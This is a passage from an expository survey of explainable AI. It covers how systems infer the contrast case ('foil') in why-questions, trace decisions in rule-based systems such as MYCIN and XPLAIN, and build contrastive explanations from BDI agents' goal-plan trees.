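The outcome seems to change which alternatives people consider. Before anyone acts, Frank is an obvious person to do something about the heat. Once Sally has opened the window, the natural alternative is that she turns on the air conditioning. A system should therefore look for alternatives to what happened, instead of assuming that the foil is whatever was most likely beforehand. However, the experiment measured whether participants agreed about what a questioner probably meant, not whether they were right, because there was no real questioner.

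Language models gave mixed results on the same task. Llama-3.1-70B's most frequent choice matched the human favourite in 12 of the 15 stories, and GPT-5.2's in 10. Two small models matched it in 6 and 5, about what random guessing would achieve. Newer models have replaced all four and may do better, but a designer would need to test them on this task before relying on their guesses.

### Guessing which rule the user expected

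In a smart home or office, the possible alternatives are easier to list because each automatic action comes from a rule. Herbold, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2024), in *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems*, built a home-automation plugin that guesses which rule the user most likely expected to fire.

The plugin begins by sorting the situation into one of three cases: an unexpected action occurred, nothing occurred, or there was an error. After an error, it takes the last rule that fired before the error as the expected one, with no ranking. If an unexpected action occurred, it discards the rule that fired and any others with the same action, then scores the remaining rules on four factors:

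- **Similar conditions.** The score is the number of conditions that the candidate shares with the rule that fired, divided by the number of distinct conditions in the two rules together. Suppose a fan rule requires heat and a person in the room, and an air-conditioning rule requires both of these and a summer month. Their similarity is 2/3. A user could easily think that the wrong one of two similar rules applied.
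- **Ownership.** A rule scores 1 if the user created it and 0 otherwise.
- **Frequency.** This is how often the rule has fired in a given period.
- **Past explanations.** This is how often the system has explained the rule.

If nothing occurred, there is no fired rule to compare, so the plugin uses only the last three factors.

It combines the scores with TOPSIS, a standard method for ranking options on several criteria. TOPSIS first puts the factors on a common scale by dividing each score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores for that factor. It then constructs an imaginary best rule from the highest value on each factor and an imaginary worst rule from the lowest. A candidate's final score depends on its straight-line distance from each:

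$$s = \frac{d_{\text{worst}}}{d_{\text{worst}} + d_{\text{best}}}$$

The rule with the highest score supplies the foil. Herbold and colleagues give all the factors equal weight.

Their first test scenario concerns a light outside a meeting room, which is orange when the room is occupied and green when it is free. Alice sees people leaving, assumes that the meeting is over and asks why the light is still orange. Three candidates remain:

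| Candidate rule | Similarity | Alice's rule? | Times fired | Times explained | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green if the room is free | 0.333 | 1 | 65 | 3 | 0.830 |
| Off in the evening | 0 | 1 | 90 | 0 | 0.450 |
| Blue if rain is due at lunchtime | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.356 |

The plugin correctly picks the green rule. It fills in a sentence pattern ("this occurred instead of that because…") and has a language model tidy the grammar. The similarity score has a large effect here because the other two candidates score zero, so rescaling raises 0.333 to 1.

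The plugin finds the intended foil in the second, third and fourth scenarios. In the second, Bob expects the light to be blue because he wrote the rain rule and it is raining at lunchtime. In the third, the light is off because of an installation fault, and Bob expects orange. In the fourth, Alice finds the light off in the morning because the door isn't fully closed, and she expects green.

These scenarios show that the method can turn a request into a finished sentence, but not that it can identify what real users expect, because Herbold and colleagues chose the foils themselves and tested no users. They describe the frequency and explanation counts in Alice's first case as "just random assumptions", and the results can depend on them. They give no scores for Bob's rain case. With Alice's counts and only the ownership changed, the formula gives 0.55 to the green rule and 0.50 to the rain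 rule, so it would pick the wrong one, though other counts could reverse that order.

Finding the right foil also doesn't guarantee a good answer. The plugin's answer to Bob is that the light is orange instead of blue because someone is in the meeting room. If the forecast had predicted the rain, Bob's rule applied too, and the answer doesn't explain why the orange rule took precedence. The answer needs to include which rule ranked higher, as does the delivery robot's answer to the waiting customer. The later generator by Trapp and colleagues covers such cases by checking whether a higher-ranked rule pre-empted the expected one.

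Besch and Gerstenberg's results suggest another weakness. Ownership, frequency and past explanations all concern what a user would have expected beforehand, which was the poorest guide to the foil in their experiment. Only the similarity of conditions depends on what actually happened, and the plugin can't use it when nothing happened. The candidates are also limited to the actions of existing rules, so the plugin can't tell when a user expected a deleted rule to run or the light to stay as it was.

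### Predicting what a typical person would choose

When an agent recommends something, the foil may be what the user would have picked. Buçinca and colleagues predict that choice with a model of how laypeople choose exercises for fictional people. The model scores each exercise on its intensity and on how well it fits the person's goals and preferences. It learned how laypeople weigh these factors from 100 choices by 20 people. For Natalie, who wants stronger muscles and more flexibility, the AI recommends pilates and the predicted foil is resistance training. The explanation can then focus on flexibility, for which pilates is better.

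This method needs no input from the user, and it can find foils that the system's own ranking would miss. Much of the earlier work uses the system's second choice as the foil, but the two methods disagreed in 35 to 40 percent of cases. However, the model of laypeople was only moderately accurate. It correctly predicted 69 percent of the time which of two exercises people would prefer, compared with 50 percent for guessing. People's choices varied considerably, so a single model of the typical person will often be wrong about an individual. Buçinca and colleagues suggest personalised models, which would need a record of each user's past choices.

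Showing a foil alongside a recommendation can also influence the user's choice. When participants rejected the AI's suggestion, they were more likely to choose the foil if they could see it, and the effect was about as large for a random foil as for a predicted one. This matters most for advice about a decision the user has yet to make.

### Why "rather than not doing it" fails

A system with no information about the user can always fall back on the foil "rather than not doing it". Sometimes this is what the questioner means, as when Willie Sutton was asked why he robbed banks. But "not doing it" usually covers many alternatives. In an example from *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), thirst explains why Elmo drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea.

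For the delivery robot, "not going to the charger" could mean staying put, delivering the parcel or breaking down on the way. The low battery explains why it didn't stay put. Explaining why it didn't deliver the parcel also requires the ranking of the rules, and explaining why it didn't break down requires the working motor. As Lipton argued, an answer to this foil would have to list all the causes, because it must exclude every alternative. A system can shorten the answer by considering only one alternative, such as staying put, but then it is guessing the foil without any evidence about the user.

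### Which questions people ask, and when

How often a system needs a foil depends on what people ask it, and studies differ greatly on how common why-questions are. They made up 157 of the 168 questions in Krarup and colleagues' study, but less than a tenth of those that Wachowiak and colleagues collected. Much of this difference is probably due to the settings, since Krarup and colleagues were interested in users who already know the planning problem well, while Wachowiak's participants saw unfamiliar robots and could also ask what else the robots could do. People's questions also depend on what they have already seen. Questions about the details of a task made up 36 percent of those asked after a written report, but only 16 percent of those asked after a video.

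People's questions also change as they get to know a system. Krarup and colleagues describe a project that used a planner to automate drilling. During early development, users mainly asked about the planner's model as a whole, to check that it was correct. Once they trusted it, they asked more about particular actions and the alternatives to them. Finding the foil therefore matters more once people know an agent well enough to expect something specific from it.

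### Noticing and repairing a wrong foil

Suppose a customer waiting for a parcel asks the delivery robot why it went to the charger. The robot wrongly assumes that the customer expected it to stay put, and answers that its battery was below 20 percent. The customer asks again, because they needed to know that charging takes priority over delivery. The robot has to change the foil from staying put to delivering the parcel, since repeating or rewording its first answer won't help.

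Another sign of a wrong foil is that the reason given would explain the user's alternative equally well. For example, being hot gave Elizabeth a reason both to open the door and to turn on the air conditioning.

A follow-up question often supplies what the first one left out. If the customer asks, "But why didn't you deliver my parcel?", the robot now has the foil and can explain the ranking. In *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service*, users who realise that their first question was incomplete can build a tree of further questions. The system has to distinguish a correction from a refinement. "I meant the delivery" replaces the assumed foil, while "and what if you had delivered before noon?" keeps it and adds a condition.

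Stating the assumed foil in the answer makes mistakes easier to notice. A customer who hears "I went to the charger rather than staying here because my battery was low" has something specific to correct, while one who hears only "My battery was low" may accept it as complete and never learn about the ranking. The fact that a user stops asking questions is therefore weak evidence that the system found the right foil. In Krarup and colleagues' system, the exchange ends when the user is satisfied, and some users may stop because they decided their own plan was better.

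## Tracing an action back to rules and facts

Identifying the foil determines what to compare, but the reasons must come from the agent. An agent that follows written rules can supply these reasons from a trace of its facts, rules and choices. MYCIN did this in the 1970s, and most later tools work much the same way.

### Asking MYCIN why and how

MYCIN advised doctors on infections by reasoning backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it tried the rules with conclusions about its identity. If a rule depended on an unknown fact, MYCIN made finding that fact a new goal and tried the rules for it. It continued this way until it reached a question that only the doctor could answer.

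According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, MYCIN's explanations grew out of a debugging command called RULE, which Edward Shortliffe had added to display the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team realised that showing a doctor the same rule in English would partly justify the question MYCIN was asking. Randall Davis then turned RULE into WHY, which users could repeat to move up the chain of goals, and added HOW to move down it.

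Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, reproduce a consultation in which MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, lists three findings it has already established, and prints the rule that connects them. Under that rule, an infection from outside the hospital would be strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale) for one family of bacteria. When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN gives the next goal up, which is to identify the organism. The doctor then asks HOW MYCIN established one of the three findings, and MYCIN prints the rule it used. When the doctor asks HOW about another, the organism's reaction to a laboratory stain, the chain ends because the doctor had supplied that fact in answer to question 11.

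WHY in MYCIN therefore meant "why do you want to know?" Someone who asks the delivery robot why it went to the charger wants the kind of answer MYCIN gave to HOW, which traces a conclusion back to facts.

MYCIN answered questions about its reasoning from a "history tree". Each node was a goal and listed the rules MYCIN had tried for it, with whether each rule had succeeded or why it had failed. When a doctor asked why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus, the program found the one rule that could have concluded it, Rule 033, which required a spherical organism. MYCIN had never tried the rule because it had already established that this organism was not spherical. If the doctor asked why not, MYCIN answered that the organism was definitely rod-shaped, which excluded every other shape. The program could also handle questions with a false premise. If a doctor asked why it had not concluded that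 the organism was *E. coli* when it had, it explained how it had reached that conclusion.

### What the chain of rules leaves out

In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey describes an attempt to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules with the program GUIDON. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. MYCIN could report that it had applied this rule, but the program did not contain the reason for it, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth.

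Some conditions in the rules made poor explanations. One rule applied only to alcoholic patients over 17. The age condition only reflected an assumption that children are not alcoholics, so a student who took it for medical evidence would have learned something false. The order of MYCIN's questions could also mislead. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, so it might ask about alcohol before steroids only because Rule 535 came before Rule 543.

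Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* found the same gap in a program that advised on doses of the heart drug digitalis. Its trace for a patient with a thyroid condition was mostly bookkeeping, such as adding the condition to one list and removing it from another. The important step, reducing the dose, appeared only as setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) compares such programs to a cook who can bake a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

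Swartout's remedy was a second program, XPLAIN, which wrote the adviser and recorded its reasons. XPLAIN drew on a model of causes in the body and on general principles of treatment, such as giving less of a drug to a patient who has a condition that worsens the drug's harmful effects. Low potassium and excess digitalis can both cause a dangerous heart rhythm, so XPLAIN derived the instruction to reduce the digitalis dose when potassium is low. If a doctor asked why the adviser needed the potassium level, the system gave this reasoning.

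XPLAIN had limits. It covered only a few of the conditions that make patients sensitive to digitalis, and it had no answer for doctors who were confused by a term, such as one who asked whether "stable" kidney function could mean stable but abnormal. Swartout, Paris and Moore, in *Explanations in knowledge systems*, describe a later framework that also recorded problem-solving strategies and the meanings of terms.

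Clancey proposed adding three kinds of knowledge to the rules: the causes that justify them, the broader categories their terms belong to, and the strategy for when to use them. A demonstration program restated the conditions of MYCIN's 40 rules for diagnosing bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection. For a rule about alcoholism, it explained that alcoholic patients have weak defences and can draw organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs.

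XPLAIN's justifications are more reliable than Clancey's because they came from the process that wrote the code, while his came from experts after the fact. Clancey found that doctors often could not explain why a rule they followed was correct. Medical students had long learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis. Research later discredited that explanation, but the rule still worked. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) treats such justifications as accounts of a rule's design that help people interpret and improve it, and no longer as proof that the rule is correct.

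### What to record

Suppose the delivery robot now has three rules, one of them with an exception:

1. **Urgency rule.** A parcel is urgent if its label reads "medicine".
2. **Charging rule.** Go to the charger if the battery is below 20 percent, unless there is an urgent parcel on board.
3. **Delivery rule.** Deliver if there is a parcel on board.

As before, charging outranks delivery. At 9:02 the battery is at 15 percent, there is a parcel of books on board, and the robot goes to the charger. It could do all this without storing anything. To explain it afterwards, the robot needs a log of at least the following:

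| What to record | Example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, with times and sources | Battery at 15 percent, battery sensor, 9:02 | What did the robot know? |
| Rules that applied | Charging rule and delivery rule | Why did it go to the charger? |
| Rules that failed, with the failed conditions | Urgency rule: the label read "books" | Why did it not treat the parcel as urgent? |
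| Rules that applied but lost, and the reason | Delivery rule: lower rank than charging | Why did it not deliver? |
| The choice | Go to the charger, 9:02 | What did it do? |

The time of each fact matters because facts change, and its source matters because it shows where to look for an error. A doctor who learned that a finding came from their own answer to question 11 knew which answer to correct if the finding was wrong.

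Even a complete log is not enough without knowledge of how the program chooses between rules. Scott and colleagues built this knowledge into separate routines, one for each type of question. For the delivery robot, this knowledge includes the ranking. Developers also need to keep the version of the rules that was in force at the time. If a programmer later changes the charging threshold to 30 percent, anyone who sees "the charging rule" in an older log will assume the wrong threshold.

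### One decision as a tree

With this log, the robot's decision can be written as a derivation tree, in which each line follows from the lines indented beneath it:

- The robot went to the charger.
  - The charging rule applied.
    - The battery was at 15 percent, which is below 20 (battery sensor, 9:02).
    - The exception did not apply, because the parcel was not urgent.
      - The urgency rule failed, and there is no other rule for urgency.
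        - The label read "books" (label scanner, 8:40).
  - No rule of higher rank applied.
    - The delivery rule applied, but it ranks below the charging rule.
      - There was a parcel on board (weight sensor, 8:40).

To answer "why did you go to the charger?", the robot traces the action back to the rule that produced it, and then to the facts that satisfied the rule. The full answer is that the battery was at 15 percent and the parcel was not urgent. Most people would want to hear only about the battery, because they usually take it for granted that an exception did not apply.

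To answer "why did you not deliver?", the robot starts from the foil, delivery. It looks for every rule that recommends delivery and finds one. That rule applied, so the robot looks for the rule that overrode it and finds the charging rule. It answers that the low battery triggered the charging rule, which outranks delivery unless the parcel is urgent. Mentioning the exception is useful here because a customer waiting for medicine may realise that someone mislabelled the parcel.

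### Why "why not" takes more work

An action needs only one successful rule, so a "why" answer can end once it has given that rule and its conditions. To explain why an action did not happen, the explainer has to find every rule that could have produced it and show how each one failed or lost. In the tree above, "The parcel was not urgent" follows only because the urgency rule failed and there was no other rule for urgency. With ten urgency rules, that line would need ten failures beneath it.

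The number of possible explanations grows even faster. Suppose five rules could have sent the robot out to deliver, and each failed on two conditions. One failed condition is enough to explain why a rule did not apply, so an explainer can choose either condition for each rule. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 explanations, all of them true. Making the robot deliver requires only one of the five rules to apply, but both of that rule's failed conditions have to change.

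MYCIN dealt with this by listing the failed rules and letting the doctor choose which to ask about. The lists could be long. When a doctor asked how MYCIN had used information about whether an organism needs oxygen, the program listed three rules that had used it, five that had failed because of it, and nine more that would have used it but had failed for some other reason.

Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami, who later tested why and why-not explanations on people, used a shortcut for decision trees. A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a decision. The robot's rules give this tree:

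- Is the battery below 20 percent?
  - Yes: is there an urgent parcel on board?
    - Yes: deliver.
    - No: go to the charger.
  - No: is there a parcel on board?
    - Yes: deliver.
    - No: stay.

The algorithm for "why" follows the path the agent took and lists the conditions along it. For the trip to the charger, the conditions are a battery below 20 percent and no urgent parcel. The algorithm for "why not" finds every path that ends in the foil and compares each path's conditions with the facts. As a shortcut, it can report only the path with the fewest differences.

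A tree with ten levels of yes-or-no questions can have 1,024 paths, and hundreds may end in the foil, so reporting only one of them makes the answer far easier to read. But the path with the fewest differences from the facts is not always the most useful. In the robot's tree, two paths end in delivery, and each differs from the facts in one condition, either the battery or the urgency of the parcel, so counting differences does not favor either path. If there had been no parcel, the path through the urgent parcel would still have had one difference, while the other path would have had two. Choosing the path with the fewest differences would then have given "there was no urgent parcel" as the reason for not delivering, which suggests that there was an ordinary one.

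### Justification trees in logic programming

In answer set programming, a programmer writes rules much like the robot's, and a program called a solver finds the sets of statements that satisfy them, called answer sets. *Justifying Answer Sets using Argumentation* (2014) points out that an answer set doesn't explain why any statement is in it or missing from it. A solver for the robot's rules might return only "low battery, parcel on board, go to charger".

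Arias, Carro and colleagues (2020), in *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*, get the reasons by solving the problem differently. Their system, s(CASP), starts from a question and works backwards through the rules to the facts, as MYCIN did. The search path is already a justification tree, which s(CASP) can turn into natural language. Arias and colleagues intend this version for people who know the subject, such as law or medicine, but not the programming language.

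*A System for Explainable Answer Set Programming* (Cabalar, Fandinno and Muñiz, 2020) presents xclingo, a tool that adds explanations to an ordinary solver. The programmer attaches a text to a rule in a comment line, so a standard solver can still run the program. xclingo converts these comments into extra rules, runs the solver, and uses the result to build trees from the programmer's texts. The programmer also chooses which statements to explain and which rules to show. For the robot, they could label the charging rule "the battery was too low" and leave the urgency rule out of the explanation.

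Swartout observed that people can change code and its prepared explanations separately, so the two may stop matching. These labels have the same weakness. xclingo takes the tree's shape from the real derivation, but if a programmer raises the charging threshold without updating the label, the tree will still be correct except for a wrong sentence in it.

Tools for answer sets must also avoid circular explanations. If one rule derives A from B and another derives B from A, then "A because of B" and "B because of A" are each correct steps, but together they explain nothing. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (2026) therefore counts a graph of supporting rules as an explanation only if it contains no cycles. MYCIN had the same problem and skipped any rule that would have led back to its original question.

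*Explanations for Answer Set Programming* (2023) uses graphs that rest on as few assumptions as possible to explain why statements are missing as well as why they are present. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* also describes another way to answer a why-not question, which is to look for a similar program in which the foil does occur.

### Questions to a running program

The same ideas help programmers find faults. The Whyline, a debugging tool by Andrew Ko and Brad Myers, lets a programmer ask why a program did one thing or why it did not do another. Winikoff (2017) summarises the tool's results in *Debugging Agent Programs with "Why?" Questions*. Programmers using Alice, a language for beginners, found faults eight times faster with the Whyline. In Java, novices with the tool were about twice as fast as more experienced programmers without it. These are large effects, but they concern people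 who could read the code and were looking for a fault.

Winikoff adapts the method to agents that pursue goals in a changing environment. He defines an explanation of an action as an earlier point at which the agent could have taken a different path that would have prevented the action. A method is complete if it can find all such points. Because there are usually many, his system reports the nearest ones and lets the programmer ask "why?" again, until the only answer left is that the programmer gave the agent that goal.

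His agents use a language based on AgentSpeak, in which a program is an ordered list of plans. Each plan has an event that triggers it, a condition and a series of steps. When an event occurs, the agent takes the first plan whose condition holds. In the simplest case, the answer to "why did you do step S?" has four parts:

$$\text{why}(S) = \text{event}(t) \;\wedge\; G \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_i \neg G_i \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_j \text{succeeded}(S_j)$$

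The event *t* occurred, and the condition *G* of the plan containing S was true. The conditions *Gᵢ* of all earlier plans for that event were false, and every step *Sⱼ* before S in the plan succeeded. If an earlier plan applied but failed, the answer instead gives the reason it failed.

A programmer who expected the agent to do step S may ask, "why did you not do S?" If only one plan contains S, there are three possible answers: the plan's condition was false, the agent started the plan but it failed before reaching S, or another plan succeeded first. If several plans contain S, the agent has to give an answer for each plan.

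Winikoff's example is an agent that has to deliver a red, a yellow and a blue block, in that order. It fetches the blue block, then goes to a second blue block and fails to pick it up because it is already holding one. The programmer asks why it tried to pick up the second block, and the answer includes the plan's condition: the second block is blue, blue is the next colour, and the agent is not holding that block. The programmer asks why the agent did not go to the delivery point instead, and learns that it did so later. The programmer next asks why the condition was true, and then why the agent believed it was not holding the second block. The answer is that the agent had believed this since the start. The programmer then sees that the plan should have checked whether the agent was holding any block.

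The programmer found the faulty condition with four questions, but the answers did not show that it was faulty, because the agent's belief was true and the plan applied exactly as written. To recognize the fault, the programmer had to know what the condition was for. Clancey and Swartout found that expert systems lacked this kind of knowledge.

### Recording a robot's whole run

The Whyline keeps its trace in memory, and its creators note that it does not suit programs that run for more than a few minutes or handle a lot of data. This is a problem for robots, which may work all day. Koeman, Dennis and colleagues use omniscient debugging in *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, which records enough to reconstruct the agent's state at any moment.

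The method saves space by storing changes to the agent's beliefs instead of the full set each time. Suppose a robot has 1,000 beliefs and updates them ten times a second. Saving all of them at every update would produce 36 million entries an hour. If only three beliefs change each second, saving the changes would produce 10,800. To find out what the robot believed at 9:02, the software starts from the initial beliefs and applies the changes up to that time. In earlier work, Koeman, Koen Hindriks and Catholijn Jonker found that recording changes avoids the significant slowdown of storing the full state at every step. Koeman and colleagues give no timings for the newer method, which also records the plans the agent considered and selected, so it is unclear how much it would slow a working robot.

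An agent of this kind can work on several tasks in turn, so the event just before an action may belong to a different task. Koeman and colleagues give each task a number and follow it through the log. To explain an action, their system finds the latest plan selection with that action's task number, then the belief and the event that led to that selection. The system shows more only if the user clicks for it.

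Koeman and colleagues also adapt the answers for people who are not programmers. They leave out the success of all the earlier steps in a plan, which Winikoff's answers include, because they think users would not count it as part of an explanation. A dictionary for each application turns the program's terms into ordinary phrases. They tried the system on software that guides an unmanned aircraft between the legs of an oil rig, and the software's developers said the explanations would be useful to their users. No users tested the explanations, and the prototype answers only "why" questions.

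### Where traces fall short

A full log is very hard to read. In one example from Koeman and colleagues, it takes seven entries to record that a robot has added the goal of holding some rubble. Stopping the explanation early helps, and so does choosing what to include based on the listener. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) built a prototype that uses ratings of each concept's complexity and importance to give novices and experts different parts of the same chain. Any such filter can also remove a part that the listener needs. For example, rating the robot's ranking as a technical detail would hide it from the customer whose parcel did not arrive.

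Missing facts are harder to notice because the tree can look complete without them. If the robot's scanner fails to read the label on a parcel of medicine, the urgency rule fails and the robot treats the parcel as ordinary. The explanation would be that the parcel was not urgent, when in fact the robot did not know whether it was. Winikoff raises a related objection to Hindriks's proposal to treat "why do you not believe this?" as the same question as "why do you believe the opposite?" An agent may lack a belief because it never did something that would have produced it, such as scanning the label again. If a fact is wrong rather than missing, such as a battery sensor reading of 15 percent when the battery is at 60, the trace still accurately explains why the robot went to the charger, and it identifies the sensor to check.

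Some rules only restate the action. If a robot has the rule "if the current task is charging, go to the charger", the first answer to "why did you go to the charger?" is that its task was charging. The trace has to continue back to whatever set the task. This may be impossible if the task came from a learned component, because the log will contain the component's output but no rule that produced it.

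*Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) describes how later expert systems offered more than traces. They first began to explain their overall strategy, and then to take into account what the user already knew. The paper also cites the view that systems are still poor at justifying their individual steps.

These problems support Miller's claim that a causal chain is not yet an explanation, at least when a system displays the whole chain and leaves the user to make sense of it. The claim is weaker when people can move through the chain by asking questions. Winikoff's programmer never saw the whole trace, only a few links in each answer, and chose which one to follow. A chain of causes can be enough explanation for someone who knows the program that well. A customer who does not know that the robot ranks its rules cannot ask about the ranking, so the system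 has to select it for them, and it needs the foil to do that.

Selecting links from a trace can explain an action only if the trace contains the reason. MYCIN's history tree did not include the fact that tetracycline blackens children's teeth, so a student could not have learned it from any selection of links. Similarly, the robot's trace ends at the fact that its battery was below 20 percent, and anyone who wants to know why the limit is 20 has to ask the person who wrote the rule.

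## Answering from the agent's goals, beliefs and preferences

The delivery robot's trace ends at its battery threshold because its program contains no goals. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent's program represents its beliefs (the facts it holds about the world), desires (the goals it is trying to achieve) and intentions (the plans it has committed to). Malle found that people explain deliberate actions by beliefs, desires and valuings, so a program can explain a BDI agent's action in familiar terms using the same data the agent used to choose it.

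*Why Bad Coffee?*, by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, presents a way to answer "why did you do X?" from the agent's goals, beliefs and preferences. In February 2026, Winikoff extended it to "why did you do X instead of F?", where F is the foil. Both versions use a goal-plan tree, a diagram of an agent's goals, the alternative ways to reach each goal, and the actions each way consists of.

### The coffee tree

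In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee and has three ways to get it. The kitchen machine makes free but bad coffee and needs a staff card. A pod machine in the office of a colleague, Ann, makes decent free coffee. A shop sells good but expensive coffee.

- Get coffee (choose one)
  - Kitchen coffee, if a staff card is available (do in order)
    - Get a staff card (choose one)
      - Get own card, if the agent has one
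      - Get a colleague's card, if a colleague is available
    - Go to the kitchen
    - Get the coffee
  - Office coffee, if Ann is in her office (do in order)
    - Go to the office
    - Get a pod
    - Get the coffee
  - Shop coffee, if the agent has money (do in order)
    - Go to the shop
    - Pay
    - Get the coffee

The lines with nothing beneath them are actions. An action can have a pre-condition, which must hold before the agent can do it, and a post-condition, which holds afterwards. For example, getting a card has the post-condition that the agent has a card, and this is a pre-condition of getting coffee in the kitchen.

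All the other lines are goals. Some goals require every step beneath them, either in a fixed order or in any order. Others require only one of the options beneath them, and Winikoff distinguishes three types. In a free choice, the agent may take any option whose condition holds. In an ordered choice, it takes the first such option on a list. In an exclusive choice, no two conditions hold at once, so at most one option is available.

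### Collecting the reasons for an action

To answer "why did you do X?", the algorithm collects three kinds of reason from the tree and the record of what the agent did:

1. Goals come from the lines above X. The algorithm skips any goal that only offers a choice, because the option beneath it is more informative. "I want kitchen coffee" already implies "I want coffee".
2. Beliefs come from three places. The first is the pre-conditions of X and of every action before it, except those that an earlier step was bound to bring about. The second is the conditions on X itself and on the goals above it. The third is the options that the agent could not take because their conditions failed.
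3. Preferences come from the options that were open but that the agent did not take. The algorithm concludes that the agent preferred the option it took.

The type of choice affects the last two kinds. In an ordered choice, the algorithm reports only the failed conditions of options earlier on the list. In an exclusive choice, it reports no failed conditions, because the condition that held implies that the others failed. It reports preferences only for free choices.

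Suppose the agent has money and its own card, a colleague could lend it another, and Ann is out. The agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there. If someone asks, "Why did you get your own card?", the algorithm returns six factors, made up of one goal, three beliefs and two preferences. In English, the answer might be, "I wanted kitchen coffee, a staff card was available, I had my own card, Ann was not in her office, I prefer kitchen coffee to shop coffee, and I prefer getting my own card to getting a colleague's." This answer is accurate but much longer than most people would want.

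### Using the foil as a filter

When asked "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?", the algorithm explains why the agent got its own card but leaves out anything that doesn't help explain why it didn't get a colleague's. It drops goals above both actions, along with the conditions on those goals. Of the choices above both actions, it keeps only the lowest, because that is where the paths to the outcome and the foil separate.

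| Factor | Source | With a colleague's card as the foil |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: kitchen coffee | Goal above the action | Dropped, because either card would serve this goal |
| Belief: the agent has its own card | Condition of the action | Kept |
| Belief: a staff card is available | Condition of the kitchen option | Dropped, because both cards come under the kitchen option |
| Belief: Ann is not in her office | Rejected option whose condition failed | Dropped, because it affected the choice of coffee, not of card |
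| Preference: kitchen over shop coffee | Open option not taken | Dropped for the same reason |
| Preference: own card over a colleague's | Open option not taken | Kept |

The answer is now "I had my own card, and I prefer getting it to getting a colleague's."

The algorithm also drops the pre-conditions of earlier actions. This doesn't change the answer about the card, which concerns the agent's first action, but it does change the answer about the second. The answer to "Why did you go to the kitchen?" has five factors, including that the agent had its own card. Asking "Why did you go to the kitchen instead of the shop?" removes that factor and leaves four, because having the card was a pre-condition of the previous step. Winikoff justifies this with Grice's maxims, arguing that someone who asks about an action implies that it was the first one they did not expect. This assumption fails for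 someone who saw only the end of the run.

A filter can remove information the person needs if it uses the wrong foil. In another of Winikoff's scenarios, a robot flips a pancake with a spatula. If the foil is tossing the pancake, the filtered explanation is "I have a spatula". But a person who expected the robot to leave the pancake in the pan for longer needs to know that the first side was ready, which the filter has removed.

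### Valid foils and unstated foils

A foil should be something the agent could have done instead of the outcome. Checking this directly would mean searching through possible runs, so Winikoff uses a simpler test on the tree. The outcome and the foil must lie under different options of the same choice, and each must be a possible first action of its option. Getting the agent's own card therefore has three valid foils: getting a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop.

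If the questioner gives no foil, the algorithm answers for every valid foil and combines the results:

$$E(X, ?) = \bigcup_{F \,\in\, \text{valid}(X)} E(X, F)$$

Here *E(X, F)* is the set of factors that explain X against the foil F. A factor is removed only if it is irrelevant to every valid foil. This cautious rule can leave the answer as long as before. In the coffee example, when the foil is going to the shop, the two paths separate at the top of the tree, so all six factors remain.

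Under Lipton's Difference Condition, two of those six do not explain why the agent got its card rather than going to the shop. Ann's absence explains why the agent did not go to her office, and the preference between cards explains which card it got. The algorithm includes Ann's absence because it reports every rejected option at the point where the paths separate, not just the foil. It includes the preference because the choice of card is on the path to the outcome but not on the path to the foil.

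The rule can also return nothing. For example, going to the kitchen has no valid foils, because the agent had already chosen kitchen coffee in the first step, when it got the card. A system that used this rule would then need to give the full explanation or explain the earlier choice instead.

### How much shorter the answers are

Winikoff tested the filter on 1,000 randomly generated trees, each with at least 20 nodes, at most five levels, and two to five branches under each goal. These limits came from an existing tree for a pancake-making agent. For every action in every tree, the test program generated a run that included the action, then compared the length of the full explanation with that of the contrastive explanation for each valid foil.

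Once the full explanation has more than about ten factors, the median length of the contrastive explanation stays about the same as the full one grows. The filter's structure helps explain this, because extra levels above the point where the two paths separate add goals, conditions and preferences to the full explanation but not to the contrastive one. Contrastive explanations were also substantially shorter for two trees that Winikoff did not generate, one for an elevator controller and one for a logistics application.

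The test only counts factors. The conditions in a random tree have no meaning, so nobody could judge whether the filter kept the right ones. Every comparison also used a specific foil, so the result doesn't show that answers are shorter when the questioner leaves the foil out.

### Fixed patterns

A simpler approach is to decide in advance which parts of the tree to report. Harbers, Broekens and colleagues tried this in *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models* for virtual characters in training games, where trainees need to understand the characters' behaviour. They compared several patterns, including the goal directly above the action, the goal two levels up, the belief that allowed the action, and the next goal or action in the plan.

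Preferences differed across the three studies by Harbers and colleagues. Twenty people who knew nothing about firefighting mostly preferred explanations that gave the character's beliefs. They chose these for 85 percent of the actions that were one option among several, and for 97 percent of the actions the character took only under certain conditions. Eight navy instructors preferred goals. For steps in a fixed sequence, they chose the goal directly above the action 51 percent of the time and the belief 28 percent. Thirty people who knew how to make pancakes also rated goals somewhat higher than beliefs. Harbers and colleagues suggest that newcomers can guess a character's goal more easily than its beliefs, so they learn more from being told a belief. But the studies also used different tasks, so expertise may not fully explain the difference.

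The explanations people wrote or selected themselves contained between one and two elements on average. The recommended default is therefore one goal and one belief, each from directly above the action. Broekens, Harbers and colleagues, in *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, similarly conclude from the pancake study that the goal alone is not enough to explain any type of action.

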